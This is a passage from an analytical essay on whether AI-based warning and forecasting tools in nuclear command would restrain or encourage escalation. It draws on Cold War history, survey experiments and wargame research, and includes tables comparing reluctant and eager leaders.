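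But the new information also made a surprise attack look possible. During the Berlin crisis that September, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, examined a plan to destroy the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces with a small number of bombers. Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* recounts that some of his colleagues were horrified. Kennedy never ordered the attack, and the planners recognised that surviving Soviet weapons might kill millions of Americans. Von Hippel argues that by disclosing that the Soviets were behind, the United States may have encouraged Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba.

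Supporters of the information argument can point out that both superpowers later came to depend on satellites to verify arms control agreements, and that in 1972 they promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification. Each could count the other's silos, but neither could hope to destroy all the submarines at sea, so better information created much less temptation to strike first and less fear of a first strike.

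Horowitz argues that such conditions will largely determine how dangerous AI is. The more confident a country is in its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He thinks North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate because they have more reason to fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike. He admits there is not yet enough evidence to test this.

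If Horowitz is right, the same American tracking technology that Russia might tolerate could lead North Korea to prepare to launch sooner or to give local commanders more authority. The technology would then make North Korea more dangerous, even as it gave an American president better information about North Korean forces.

### When less uncertainty means less restraint

Better information may not restrain escalation even if it is accurate. Schelling thought that shared risk discourages leaders from escalating. If a leader holds back for fear of losing control, a tool that reduces this fear may make a nuclear strike more likely.

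The table compares two leaders who have a perfectly calibrated tool and strike only when more than 90% confident that the war will stay limited. Before using the tool, the reluctant leader's confidence is below 90% and the eager leader's is above it. For each leader, the tool is equally likely to give a high or a low forecast.

| Leader | Confidence without the tool | Forecast from the tool | Chance of a strike | Chance of general war after a strike, overall |
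|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 80% | 95% or 65% | Rises from 0 to 50% | Rises from 0 to 2.5% |
| Eager | 92% | 99% or 85% | Falls from 100% to 50% | Falls from 8% to 0.5% |

On average, accurate information does not raise or lower a leader's confidence, because the high and low forecasts have to average out to the leader's original estimate, as they do here. But the forecasts' effect on the decision depends on what the leader would have done without them. If the leader was not going to strike, the tool can change the decision only by causing a strike, and if the leader was, only by preventing one.

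No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, which suggests that most have been reluctant, so the first row is worrying. A supporter could reply that a reluctant leader strikes only when doing so is worthwhile by the leader's own standards, and that holding back may also have bad consequences, such as losing a war to an aggressor. The reply is fair if those standards are sound, but people in other countries, who could die in a general nuclear war without having had any say in the decision, might reasonably disagree that they are.

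A British survey experiment offers some indirect evidence that people are more willing to yield to nuclear threats they think no one can easily call off. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) gave members of parliament and the public a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. A forecast that the threat was empty, or that any exchange would soon stop, might have had the opposite effect. But the experiment did not test forecasts, and backing down would have meant abandoning an ally.

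Fear of losing control does not always make people cautious. The Stanford wargame researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, interviewed in Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, said that players who feared a total breakdown of their command system often wanted to let algorithms launch a nuclear counterstrike. She also worries that leaders will use AI to reduce uncertainty without understanding the technology.

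The effect of better information therefore depends on which uncertainty it reduces. A leader who is unsure whether their own missiles and communications will survive the next hour has a reason to act before losing them, so information that reduces this uncertainty should make the leader calmer. But uncertainty about how the opponent will respond gives a leader a reason to wait, which better information may remove.

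### Before and after the first nuclear explosion

Most of the evidence that information restrains escalation comes from situations in which no one has yet used a nuclear weapon. Early and Gartzke studied whether serious disputes occur, and Lin-Greenberg's teams were responding to the loss of a single aircraft. Much of the benefit of early-warning software could also come at this stage, from preventing a response to an attack that never happened. That benefit would not depend on anyone believing that nuclear war can be limited.

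After a nuclear explosion, the country attacked would need to know how many weapons had arrived, whether more were coming and whether its own forces could still retaliate. Reliable reports that its remaining launchers were safe would give its leaders a reason to wait, but the attacker could have a reason to strike again if it had reliable reports of where those launchers were. Better sensors could help end the exchange or make it larger, depending on which side has them and what they cover.

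Better information could also make limited nuclear use more tempting. A president who knows that Russia can accurately count incoming missiles has a better reason to think Russia will recognise a small strike as small. Some of the president's extra confidence would be justified, because control would have improved. But the president would be wrong to conclude that Russia would therefore choose a small response.

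Lin suggests tests for lower-risk uses of AI in nuclear forces, including clear criteria for judging the system, time for human review and the ability to isolate it if it fails. Warning software can meet some of these because engineers can try it on ordinary missile launches. However, the time for review may be very short. A forecast of how a government will respond to a nuclear strike may allow days for review, but there are no past cases to judge it by.

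The likely effect of better information depends on several conditions at once.

| Condition | More likely to dampen escalation | More likely to embolden |
|---|---|---|
| What the leader would do without it | Strike | Hold back |
| What it reveals | False alarms, the size of an attack, the safety of one's own forces | Where the opponent's remaining weapons are |
| Who has it | Both sides, and each knows the other has it | One side, secretly |
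| The opponent's ability to retaliate | Secure | Doubtful |
| How it describes an opponent's likely response | As a danger to investigate | As a precise probability that the strike will stay limited |

These conditions can conflict. If American sensors showed that North Korea was not preparing to launch, a president who had been about to attack might decide to wait. But the same sensors might also locate nearly all of North Korea's launchers, which could lead a president who had been willing to wait to attack. North Korea could not easily tell whether the president had been about to attack or willing to wait.
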